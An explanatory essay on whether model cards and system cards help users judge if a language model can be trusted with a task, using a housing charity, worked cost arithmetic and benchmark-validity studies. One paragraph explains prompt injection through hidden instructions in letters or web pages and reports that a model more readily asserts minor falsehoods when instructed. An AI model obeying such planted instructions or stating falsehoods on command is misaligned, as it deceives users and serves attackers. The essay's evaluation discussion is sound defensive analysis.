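# Model reports and whether they help users judge if a language model can be trusted with a task

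## What is a model report, and what does it mean to trust a model with a task?

A model report is any published account of what an AI model does, how its developer made it, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A model card is a short, structured report, in a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A system card is a much longer document that AI companies publish with a major model, covering the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. These documents may help people decide how far to rely on a language model for a particular task, but that depends a good deal on what trusting a model means.

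Suppose the manager of a housing charity is considering using a language model to draft replies to tenants who write in about eviction notices. Some of the tenants write in Polish. The manager is considering Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026 (a successor followed in November), and finds useful information in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it. On factual questions, without documents to consult, the model declines to answer less often than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. The quality of its output varies by language. Its knowledge ends in June 2026, so its drafts won't reflect later changes in tenancy law unless someone supplies the text. Anthropic also gives results for a test of legal work, on page 192, and for two multilingual tests a few pages later.

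None of this shows whether the model will get the notice period right in a letter to a Polish-speaking tenant, but it does suggest pasting in the statute instead of relying on the model's memory, and having a Polish speaker check a batch of drafts before any are sent.

### The model and the product

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It produces text by repeating this estimate, token after token. Developers first train a base model, a general-purpose predictor of the next token, on enormous quantities of writing. They then adapt it by fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal parameters through further training, often on people's ratings of its answers, or by prompting, which steers its behaviour with written instructions without changing the parameters. An application is a product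 built around the adapted model, such as a chatbot or a search engine, and may add web search, other models, or filters on inputs and outputs.

A report may describe any of these, and a finding about one may not hold for another. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that runs on a language model. Its engineers want to know how the base model did in tests because the results help them think of uses for the model. An auditor deciding whether the finished search engine meets a standard may find those results irrelevant.

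Recent releases show that the layers can vary separately. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it gives the model on its own website, claude.ai, improved the handling of harmful requests, so a firm that accesses the model another way and leaves out such instructions may see different behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for safe responses that OpenAI measured with the system-level safeguards switched off, in order to test the underlying model. If the charity buys a tenant-advice tool that a software firm built on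 one of these models, the developer's card describes only part of that tool.

### Transparency for a purpose

In their research roadmap, Microsoft researchers Liao and Wortman Vaughan mainly argue that disclosure serves its purpose only when the people who deal with a model come away with an appropriate understanding of what it can do, where it falls short, how it works, and how to use or control its output. They concede that transparency has no agreed definition and that their focus on information leaves out social and relational aspects that other scholars study.

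They distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a model can and cannot do, from mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how its parts and processes produce the output. A driver who leaves a longer gap in the rain has functional understanding of the car, but may know nothing about how brakes work. The charity manager can rely on functional understanding in much the same way, which is fortunate because no technique available in 2023 could give even experts a complete picture of the reasoning behind a large model's output.

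The roadmap groups existing methods under four headings:

- Model reporting covers documentation, and the authors draw it wide enough to take in FAQ pages, onboarding screens and even media communication about a model.
- Publishing evaluation results means releasing test scores, whether the developer or an outside auditor ran the tests.
- Explanations try to show why a model produced a particular output, or how it works in general.
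- Communicating uncertainty means attaching to an output some signal of how likely it is to be wrong.

Reporting mostly serves functional understanding and explanations mostly serve the mechanistic kind. The headings overlap, since most reports contain evaluation results.

Liao and Wortman Vaughan propose judging a method by whether it helps its reader do what the reader set out to do. In a study they ran with collaborators, thirty programmers used a tool that suggested code and, in some conditions, highlighted the doubtful parts. Highlighting the tokens that the language model had rated least likely brought little benefit, whereas highlighting the tokens that a separate system expected a programmer to edit made the work more efficient. Both displays conveyed real information about uncertainty, but only the second suited the task of fixing code. The study was small and exploratory, and it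 tested a live display rather than a document, but a report could easily have the same problem if its statements were all true but didn't help the reader decide.

By the same rule, someone who wants a comic poem for a birthday needs very little transparency. Some goals require information that no model developer has, such as how many of the charity's letters concern an unusual kind of tenancy.

Judging a report this way seems hard on documents with several audiences. Much of Anthropic's card deals with weapons, cyberattacks and the model's conduct when it works unsupervised, and the chapter on capabilities starts on page 166. A regulator may find exactly what they need in those earlier chapters, so a system card can be good even if it fails the housing charity. Anyone judging a report therefore has to specify the reader and the purpose.

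### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday talk, people often don't distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude towards a model. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, defines reliance as a decision or action that takes the AI's recommendation into account. A model is trustworthy if it can do what the person expects. These don't always go together. The manager might trust the model but not use it because the charity's board forbids it, or distrust it but use it anyway because nobody else is free to answer the letters.

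Researchers do not always measure trust and reliance separately. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies of well-judged trust and studies of well-judged reliance largely use the same measures, such as how often a person goes along with the AI's prediction. In an experiment with "trust" in its title, researchers may therefore have measured how often participants agreed with the AI without asking about their attitude toward it.

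Liao and Wortman Vaughan side with researchers who want users to have *appropriate* trust in a model, which is high where the model is dependable and low where it is not. Technology companies, by contrast, have often treated transparency as a way to build trust. The idea of appropriate trust comes from older work on automation, which tried to help operators of industrial systems decide when to rely on their tools. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes the problem to avoid as a mismatch between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, as when the caseworker sends out a draft with the wrong deadline, and too little leads to under-reliance, as when the caseworker spends an hour rewriting a correct letter.

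A user's trust can still match a model's trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a tool because its interface looks expensive. Well-funded tools may tend to be better, so the user may never be harmed, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if someone secretly made the tool's predictions worse. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

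The same test applies to reports. People judge a system partly by its documentation, and documentation can influence them just by being there. If readers would trust a model as much after a report of poor results as after one of good results, then they are being persuaded by the report's length or the company's apparent candour.

### Trusting a model to keep a contract

People usually trust each other to do particular things. Someone might trust a neighbour to feed the cat but not to prescribe antibiotics. Jacovi and colleagues take this idea from philosophy and argue that all trust in AI is "contractual". They use "contract" to mean a stated description of the behaviour the user expects. It has no legal force, and the model does not intend to honour or break it.

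They define a model as trustworthy to a contract *C* if it is capable of maintaining *C*. A person trusts the model to *C* if the person believes it is trustworthy to *C* and accepts vulnerability to what it does. Without perceived risk there is no trust, so they give little weight to experiments that ask whether people trust a model on a trivial task.

Even "I trust it to be correct" can depend on which cases are meant. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Such a model can still be useful to someone who knows where it succeeds and fails. Suppose, for illustration, that it assesses equal numbers of loan applications from salaried and self-employed people, and is right on 90% of the salaried applications and 10% of the others. A loan officer who knows this can rely on the model for salaried applicants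 and ignore it for the rest, while a colleague who has seen only the 50% average can't use it at all. This is a strong argument for disaggregated evaluation, meaning test results broken down by group or type of input. It also shows that distrust can be useful, because the first officer can use the model only by knowing not to rely on it for self-employed applicants.

The contract has to be written down somewhere, and documentation is an obvious place. Jacovi and colleagues list which kinds of document could specify each requirement in the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. For instance, they match the performance figures in a model card with accuracy, and datasheets about training data with privacy. They urge developers to be explicit about which contracts their models maintain, so that users do not assume one that the developer never meant to offer. OpenAI does some of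 this in the Astra card, where it warns that it built certain safety tests from deliberately difficult conversations and that the error rates do not represent average use. A reader who takes those rates as a forecast for ordinary conversations is assuming a contract that OpenAI did not offer.

If we read a report on a general-purpose language model as a contract, its terms are vague. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observe that providers tend to list broad uses such as "summarization", or show sample prompts and answers, which can mislead if the provider has picked flattering ones. The charity manager will find no term covering eviction letters and will have to write one. Stating the terms also doesn't prove that the model meets them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person can believe in a contract for reasons unrelated to the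 system's trustworthiness. Users therefore need evidence that the model meets the terms, and that evidence can be faulty. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised its scores on a set of health tests on 22 September, after finding a misconfiguration in how it had run them.

### Why the task and the stakes have to be named

"Is this model trustworthy?" is thus an unfinished question. *Trust in AI* (2022) puts the point almost as a piece of notation. Given a model *f* and a contract *C*, the thing to estimate is

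P(*f* succeeds on *C* | evidence about how *f* behaves),

where P is the person's own judgement of the likelihood. Without *C* there is nothing to estimate. The context belongs in *C* as well, since a model that reads typical medical samples well may do badly on samples with rare features.

A score alone is not enough to decide how to use a model. *Trust in AI* combines scores for many contracts with an analysis of risks and consequences to set a level of human involvement, on a ten-step scale from human oversight to full machine independence. Suppose the manager believes the model will be right 97 times in 100 both at sorting incoming letters by topic and at stating the last day on which a tenant can challenge a notice. Over 500 letters, the model would make about 15 mistakes at either job. A colleague can re-sort a misplaced letter in a minute, but a wrong date can lead to someone losing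 their home. The manager could reasonably let the model sort the letters alone and require a caseworker to check every date.

People may place their trust in the base model, the application, one function of the application, or the company's name. Jacovi and colleagues regard trust in the developer as trust between people, held by proxy, and exclude it from their definition of trust in AI. A company's reputation for care may be a fair reason to believe the figures it publishes, but it is little evidence that its model can handle a particular task, such as letters in Polish.

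### Three kinds of reader

Downstream developers, who build products on somebody else's model, and the managers who buy such products must decide whether to use a model, which one, for what, and how to adapt it. Model developers write largely for this group. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) opens by saying that model cards are meant to give developers essential, summarised information. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company hopes that more detail on training data and intended uses will help developers build responsible applications. Its index page, *Model cards*, lists a separate dated card for each version, which suits someone comparing versions before buying.

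Professionals who work with the output, such as the charity's caseworkers, often had no say in choosing the model. They have to decide whether to send, check, rewrite or throw away each draft letter. They can use an average score to judge how cautious to be in general, but not to identify which letters are bad.

Members of the public decide whether to ask a chatbot a question, whether to act on the answer, and when to go to a person instead. They see a product and a brand name, and may not know which model the product uses or that a report on it exists. Some people are affected by a model they never use, such as the tenant who receives the charity's letter. For that tenant, the useful information may be how to contest what the letter says.

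The groups overlap. Liao and Wortman Vaughan mention a writer who tries out a model on different writing tasks and adapts it for each, which makes the writer both a developer and an end user. But the groups' circumstances differ enough that evidence about one is weak evidence about another. An engineer comparing models has the training to read a table of benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test tasks) and a reason to spend an afternoon on it. Designers and analysts without a background in machine learning already find standard documentation too technical and too long to read easily, and a tenant who has just received a notice has less time than either.

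## What does a model report contain?

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, originally a document of one or two pages, because people who wanted to use a trained model had no way of learning beforehand where it would fail. Researchers had found that commercial computer vision systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put those systems on the market. Similarly, crash testers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after studies showed that, in side-on crashes, women had a higher risk of serious head injury than men did. Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, therefore wanted every released model to come with test results for different groups of people and different conditions, along with a short account of what the model was for.

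### The nine fields

The table lists each field of a model card and the question it can answer for someone with a task in mind. The examples come from Mitchell and colleagues' card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Field | Question about the task | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Which model and version is this, and who made it? | Version 1, from 2018, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto |
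| Intended use | Did the developer have this task in mind, or rule it out? | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | What about the users or the setting could change the results? | Age and gender, both tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting, all untested |
| Metrics | Which mistakes did the developer count? | Four error rates |
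| Evaluation data | Do the test cases resemble the task? | Photos of celebrities |
| Training data | What did the model learn from? | Other photos from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | How well does the model do on cases like these? | Each error rate by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Whom could the model harm, and how badly? | The faces belong to public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
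| Caveats and recommendations | What remains unchecked? | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The intended use section also lists uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The smile detector's entry about emotion is another such warning. The people who labelled the photos judged how the faces looked without knowing how anyone felt, so a shop that used the detector to measure customer satisfaction would be misusing it.

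Factors include equipment and surroundings as well as people. A face detector may perform differently with another camera, and often does worse in low light. Developers should list the factors that probably matter and the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. For example, skin type probably matters to smile detection, but the photo collection had no labels for it. If the report lists skin type as untested, a reader whose users have dark skin at least knows that the detector may not work as well for them.

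The metrics field needs the most explanation, because a model can be wrong in different ways and people disagree about which is worse. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance. The people running the system may mostly want it not to miss anyone, while the people it watches may mostly want it not to pick them out by mistake. The smile detector's card has four rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
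- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as unsmiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

A model's false positive rate can be very different from the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose the housing charity wants a program to flag urgent letters, and the card lists a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 10% each. If 50 letters in 1,000 are urgent, the program will flag 45 of them and 95 that aren't urgent, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong. If 500 in 1,000 were urgent, only a tenth of its flags would be wrong. The manager can't tell how far to trust a flag without knowing roughly what share of the charity's letters are urgent, which a developer can't put on the card.

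Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to report results for combinations of categories, such as age and gender. They give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. They missed that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. Separate figures for men and for older people would similarly hide a problem with the smile detector, whose false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the detector where finding a smile matters more than noticing that there isn't one, such as in an app that picks out fun moments.

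Their other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity, and shows why a card should give the version number. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by version 5 the developers had removed much of the difference in performance. The testers measured this by putting different identity words into the same artificial sentences, because real comments about some groups are toxic unusually often. This method isolates the effect of the word, but Mitchell and colleagues list as a caveat that it covers only a small set of very specific comments.

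"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for less information about training data than about anything else. Ideally, a card would describe the training data as fully as the test data, but the paper allows for companies keeping this information secret, in which case the card should at least give the data's distribution over different groups. The paper also says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It considers it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits as well.

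At about the same time, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed something similar in *FactSheets* (2018). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the purpose, performance, safety, security and origins of an AI *service*, which may combine several models, and gives test results for the finished service. It would be the better document for the charity, because a caseworker uses the tenant-advice tool and never the model by itself.

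### Where language models strain the format

A smile detector takes a photograph and gives one of two answers, so the four error rates cover every mistake it can make. A language model has no such fixed inputs and outputs. Liao and Wortman Vaughan mention question answering, summarising, paraphrasing, rewriting and classification among its uses, and the list keeps growing. If it drafts a letter about an eviction, it could give the wrong date, use an insulting tone, or leave out the tenant's right to challenge the notice. A developer can count each kind of mistake only after deciding to look for it, and a developer with millions of customers is unlikely to check whether eviction letters mention that right.

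More factors also affect a language model's score, including the wording of the prompt, since the model may misread a request in ways that nobody predicted. With some settings, it also gives different answers to the same prompt. A score therefore applies to the particular prompts and settings used in the test.

Intended use is hard to fill in because developers can't fully anticipate what a language model can do until they see how it responds. A broad label such as "summarisation" covers summarising both a football report and a tenancy agreement. A provider can also easily produce the flattering, hand-picked examples that Liao and Wortman Vaughan warn about, by running one prompt for a letter twenty times and publishing the best result.

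The scale of training data is as much an obstacle to reporting it as secrecy is. By 2023 developers were training language models on hundreds of billions of tokens, sometimes more than a trillion, from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Often nobody had documented these collections thoroughly. Mitchell and colleagues proposed reporting a distribution over groups as a fallback, but even that is difficult when the data is a large part of the public web.

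The model may also change after the developer describes it. A software firm may fine-tune it on legal documents, and a caseworker may then steer it with examples in a prompt. Providers also update models and don't always explain what they changed. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results from the final snapshots of the model unless it notes otherwise, and names the configuration in each section. This addresses only part of the problem, because Anthropic can't specify what its customers do to the model afterwards.

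### From model card to system card

The largest developers now mostly publish system cards for their main language models, though Google DeepMind still uses the older name, "model card", for its Gemini models. OpenAI also still uses the older name for an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, a narrow tool that is much closer to the kind of model Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly two hours of reading, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The paper's companion website, the Free Systems index, lists the card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Campsie and colleagues also found that the documents serve different purposes. Some consist largely of capability scores while others concentrate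 on safety, and the number of numerical tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Developers who use the same benchmark may also give their models different tools or amounts of time to reason.

Some of the 2019 fields have shrunk, even though the reports are longer. Anthropic describes its training data and process on one page, which lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and explains how its web crawler treats sites whose owners don't want them crawled. OpenAI describes Astra's data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Neither company gives the share of each language, so the charity manager can't tell how much Polish text either model was trained on. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website about the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters,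 the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

Intended uses have largely moved into other documents. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes them as models for "the most daunting technical challenges". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra "for your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. That may help a buyer choose between Astra and Sol, but it's far vaguer than the smile detector's card. The Fable 5.1 card refers readers to Anthropic's separate Usage Policy for prohibited uses and conditions on high-risk ones. A ban on misuse is also different from a warning that the model is bad at something. The manager needs to know whether the model makes mistakes about notice periods, and may well be allowed to use it even if it does.

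One system card can also cover several models and products. OpenAI has added appendices to the Astra card for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Someone considering GPT-6.1 Terra has to know to look under Astra, because OpenAI covers Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses many of the same headings as the original.

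### How much of a card concerns ordinary work

The table gives page counts taken from the contents pages of two cards from September 2026. It covers Anthropic's card from the introduction to the end of the capabilities chapter, and OpenAI's from the safety overview up to the chapter on Preparedness, the company's programme for the most severe risks. The counts are approximate because some chapters begin partway down a page.

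| Subject | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (pages 11–205) | GPT-6 Astra (pages 4–70) |
|---|---|---|
| Overview, introduction and training | 3 pages | 3 pages |
| Danger, misuse, safeguards and alignment | 125 pages (64%) | 61 pages (91%) |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 pages (14%) | None |
| Capabilities (Anthropic); health and factual errors (OpenAI) | 40 pages (21%) | 3 pages (4%) |

Alignment here means whether the model acts as its developer intends, for instance by respecting restrictions and not deceiving users. OpenAI's share for health and factual errors would probably be even lower if the Preparedness chapter were included.

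Anthropic's 40 pages on capabilities look much more useful to the charity, but many of them cover coding, advanced mathematics, laboratory science and other difficult work. Professional tasks take up about five pages, healthcare and languages another three, and the test of factual errors, which is in the alignment chapter, about one. That makes nine pages out of 195, or just under 5%, close to OpenAI's figure. The count is crude, since one well-chosen table could be more useful than fifty pages. Still, a reader who wants to know how often the model makes mistakes in routine office work will find little information in either card.

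Some of the pages on danger matter for ordinary work. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. A charity that feeds incoming letters to a model is exposed to this, and so is any firm whose software reads its customers' messages. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks of this kind in an automated test, up from 96.23%, which means about 2 attacks in 1,000 succeeded, down from about 38. The attacks came from a program built to find weaknesses, so the result doesn't predict how often everyday messages would cause problems, but a software firm could reasonably use it to compare models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with instructions to assert minor falsehoods, which matters to anyone who writes the instructions for a customer service tool.

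The newest cards follow the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November card by section number, and the card's early chapters match those of the 5.1 card. They cover catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, safeguards, and then the safety of models that act on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moves the Preparedness assessment from chapter 10 to chapter 2, so biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement now come almost at the start.

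### Whom the reports are for

Developers' statements of purpose partly explain this. OpenAI collects its cards on a web page called *Deployment safety* and describes the contents as "the technical work we do to make our systems safe". Anthropic lists system cards among the documents it produces "to communicate our risk assessments", and its policy on catastrophic risks commits it to publishing what it finds. Neither company claims in these passages to be helping anyone choose a model for a task. Google DeepMind comes close to claiming that when it addresses its model cards to developers.

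The system cards seem to suit regulators and outside safety researchers best, rather than people deciding whether to trust a model with a task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that the cards are also long because much of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong", even when the results are what anyone would expect. A company would look terrible after an accident if it had left out a dangerous test result, but it runs no such risk by leaving out a test of routine letters.

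Downstream developers get some help from a system card, mainly from the capability scores and the prompt injection tests. Anthropic also reports that its 5.1 models match or beat Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. But developers may learn more from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a technical guide with sections on problems they may have noticed, such as the model stopping before it has finished or taking too long over easy requests. On a broad definition this guide is a model report too, and unlike the system card, it is organised around a reader's task.

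Professionals such as the caseworkers get much less. They can learn that the model sometimes makes things up, but they would have to search for this, and neither card's table of contents lists a chapter on how to check a draft. The public gets almost nothing. Anthropic opens the 5.1 card with a four-page summary, but its first substantive paragraph is about whether the model has "CB-1 capabilities", a category for help with making known chemical and biological weapons. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model might use its card to understand it better or to pursue remedies. Neither system card's table of contents lists instructions for a tenant who receives a letter with the wrong date.

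## How would a reader get from a report to a decision about a task?

Developers hardly ever test a model on the exact job a reader has in mind, so the reader has to argue from the tests in the report to the task. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Name the task, and work out what a mistake would cost.
2. Check whether the developer meant the model for such a task or warned against it.
3. Find the test that most resembles the task.
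4. Check that the developer tested the same version, with the same kind of prompt, tools and safeguards.
5. Adjust the score for one's own mix of inputs.
6. Decide whether to rely on the output, check it, or do without the model.

The hard parts are finding a test similar to the task and checking that the tested product is the one the reader would use. The arithmetic is easier, so it is a good place to start.

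### An invented example: dates in contracts

A property firm wants a language model to find the expiry date in each of its contracts. Each wrong date that goes uncorrected costs the firm $200 on average. A clerk can check the model's date against the contract for $10, and we assume for now that the clerk catches every mistake.

The report happens to cover the firm's task. The developer lists work on business documents among the intended uses, and tested the model on the same job, with the version the firm will use and a similar prompt. The model found the right date in 96% of the test contracts. At a 4% error rate, the firm would lose an average of $8 per contract, which is less than a check costs, so a manager who read no further would let the model work unchecked.

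Further down, the developer gives separate scores of 98% on typed pages and 80% on scans. Eight-ninths of the test contracts were typed, which is why the average is so high:

(8/9 × 98%) + (1/9 × 80%) = 96%

At the firm, 60% of the contracts are scans, so it should expect

(0.4 × 98%) + (0.6 × 80%) = 87.2%

That leaves 12.8% of the dates wrong, at an average loss of $25.60 per contract. In general, if *p* is the error rate, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of a check, checking saves money when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. Here *c*/*L* is 5%. The headline error rate is below that but the firm's own rate is well above it, so a firm that relied on the headline figure would wrongly skip the checks.

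The firm can do better still by applying the rule to typed pages and scans separately. For 1,000 contracts, the costs are as follows.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 128 | $25,600 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Check only the scans | $6,000 | 8 | $7,600 |

A developer who published only the average would have made the cheapest policy impossible to find.

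Real cases are more complicated. If the clerk catches only 80% of the mistakes, the error rate at which checking is worthwhile rises from 5% to 6.25%, though the model's error rate on scans is still far above that. If the clerk could find the date on a scan unaided, just as accurately, for less than $10, the firm shouldn't use the model on scans at all. This is probably more common with research or legal argument than with dates, because checking a legal argument properly can take as long as writing one.

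The number of test cases matters too. Suppose 100 of the developer's 900 test contracts were scans, and the model got 80 of those right. Its true accuracy on scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The firm should check its scans even at 87%, so this uncertainty doesn't change the decision, but it could change a closer one. The reweighting also assumes that the firm's scans resemble the developer's. If the firm's scans are faxes from the 1990s, the model's accuracy on them may be lower than 80%.

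Finally, the firm has to check what the developer counted as one success. If the firm needs ten dates from each contract, and the model has an independent 98% chance of getting each date right, the model will get all ten right in only about 82% of contracts.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

The model in this example always gives a date, but many models sometimes decline to answer. An accuracy score counts a declined answer as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. The two are very different for the firm, because the clerk can see a blank and fill it in, but a wrong date looks just like a right one.

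Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. One of its measures is how often a model guesses, instead of declining, on the questions that it can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), the company put this at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and a reader could easily conclude that 59% of Astra's answers are false. But the figure leaves out every question that Astra got right. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

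(1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on 50% of the rest. (These accuracies are invented.) The first model gets 11.8% of all questions wrong and the second gets 30% wrong, although the second has the lower guessing rate.

The formula also means that the share of all questions a model answers wrongly can't exceed its guessing rate. On this test, Argon therefore answered at most 4% of questions wrongly and Carbon at most 11%, whatever their accuracy. Astra would have needed an accuracy of at least 93% to keep its wrong answers to 4% of questions.

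A low guessing rate isn't always better, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions, guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest and declines the others, while a second is right on 80% and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. If a wrong answer costs $200 and looking up a declined question costs $5, then 100 questions cost about $510 with the first model and $2,400 with the second. If a wrong answer also costs only $5, as it might in a pub quiz, they cost $200 with the first and $100 with the second.

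Artificial Analysis ran Astra and Opus at maximum effort but Carbon at high effort. Anyone who uses a model at a lower setting may see a different rate.

### Finding the closest test

Few readers will find a test of their own task. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recommend choosing a model by checking its card for intended uses and limitations and comparing benchmark scores on leaderboards. They begin with a medical expert who wants to summarise a case. The most obvious leaderboard to check, the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, ranks models by how well they answer medical questions. Many of these questions come from exams for doctors, including those in the MedQA benchmark, which uses exams from the United States, China and Taiwan. A model could answer them very well and still leave a drug allergy out of a summary.

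MedHELM, a leaderboard that Stanford researchers maintain, is closer. It covers 121 clinical tasks, and one of its five categories is writing clinical notes. However, 14 of its 35 benchmarks are private, so the expert can't check whether those cases resemble the hospital's own. Privacy does help keep test questions out of training data. Sayed and Schuldt warn that public questions may already be in that data, which inflates models' scores.

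A test with the right name may still measure something else. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then narrowed the results to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine specialists answered 21 questions about each paper.

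Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the people in a fictional conversation believe. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so a reader often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

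Some of these problems would affect the property firm. More than four fifths of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the official one. A careless version could mark "3 April 2027" wrong because the answer key has "2027-04-03". The choice of questions can also make a score too high. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

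The percentages are rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now report many newer tests. Even so, the review is a good reason not to choose a test by its title, and reading ten of the test's questions would probably help more.

If several benchmarks are available, readers can also compare those meant to test the same ability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), such tests should produce related scores, in a pattern that distinguishes them from tests of other abilities. If three tests of "legal reasoning" rank the same models in three different orders, at least two of them are poor measures of what the reader means by legal reasoning.

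### Predicting success from abilities

A reader could ask which abilities the task requires and whether the model has them, instead of looking for a similar task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at a bar of any height, but we can't predict much from an 85% success rate without knowing how high the bars were.

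The most developed version of this idea is ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which the researchers grouped into 63 tasks. They then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

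Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low for the question, even though its third is more than sufficient.

A model with an ability of 4 would fail about half of the tasks at level 4, so its ability doesn't mean that it can be trusted with them. A firm that needs 95% accuracy has to look for tasks well below the model's ability.

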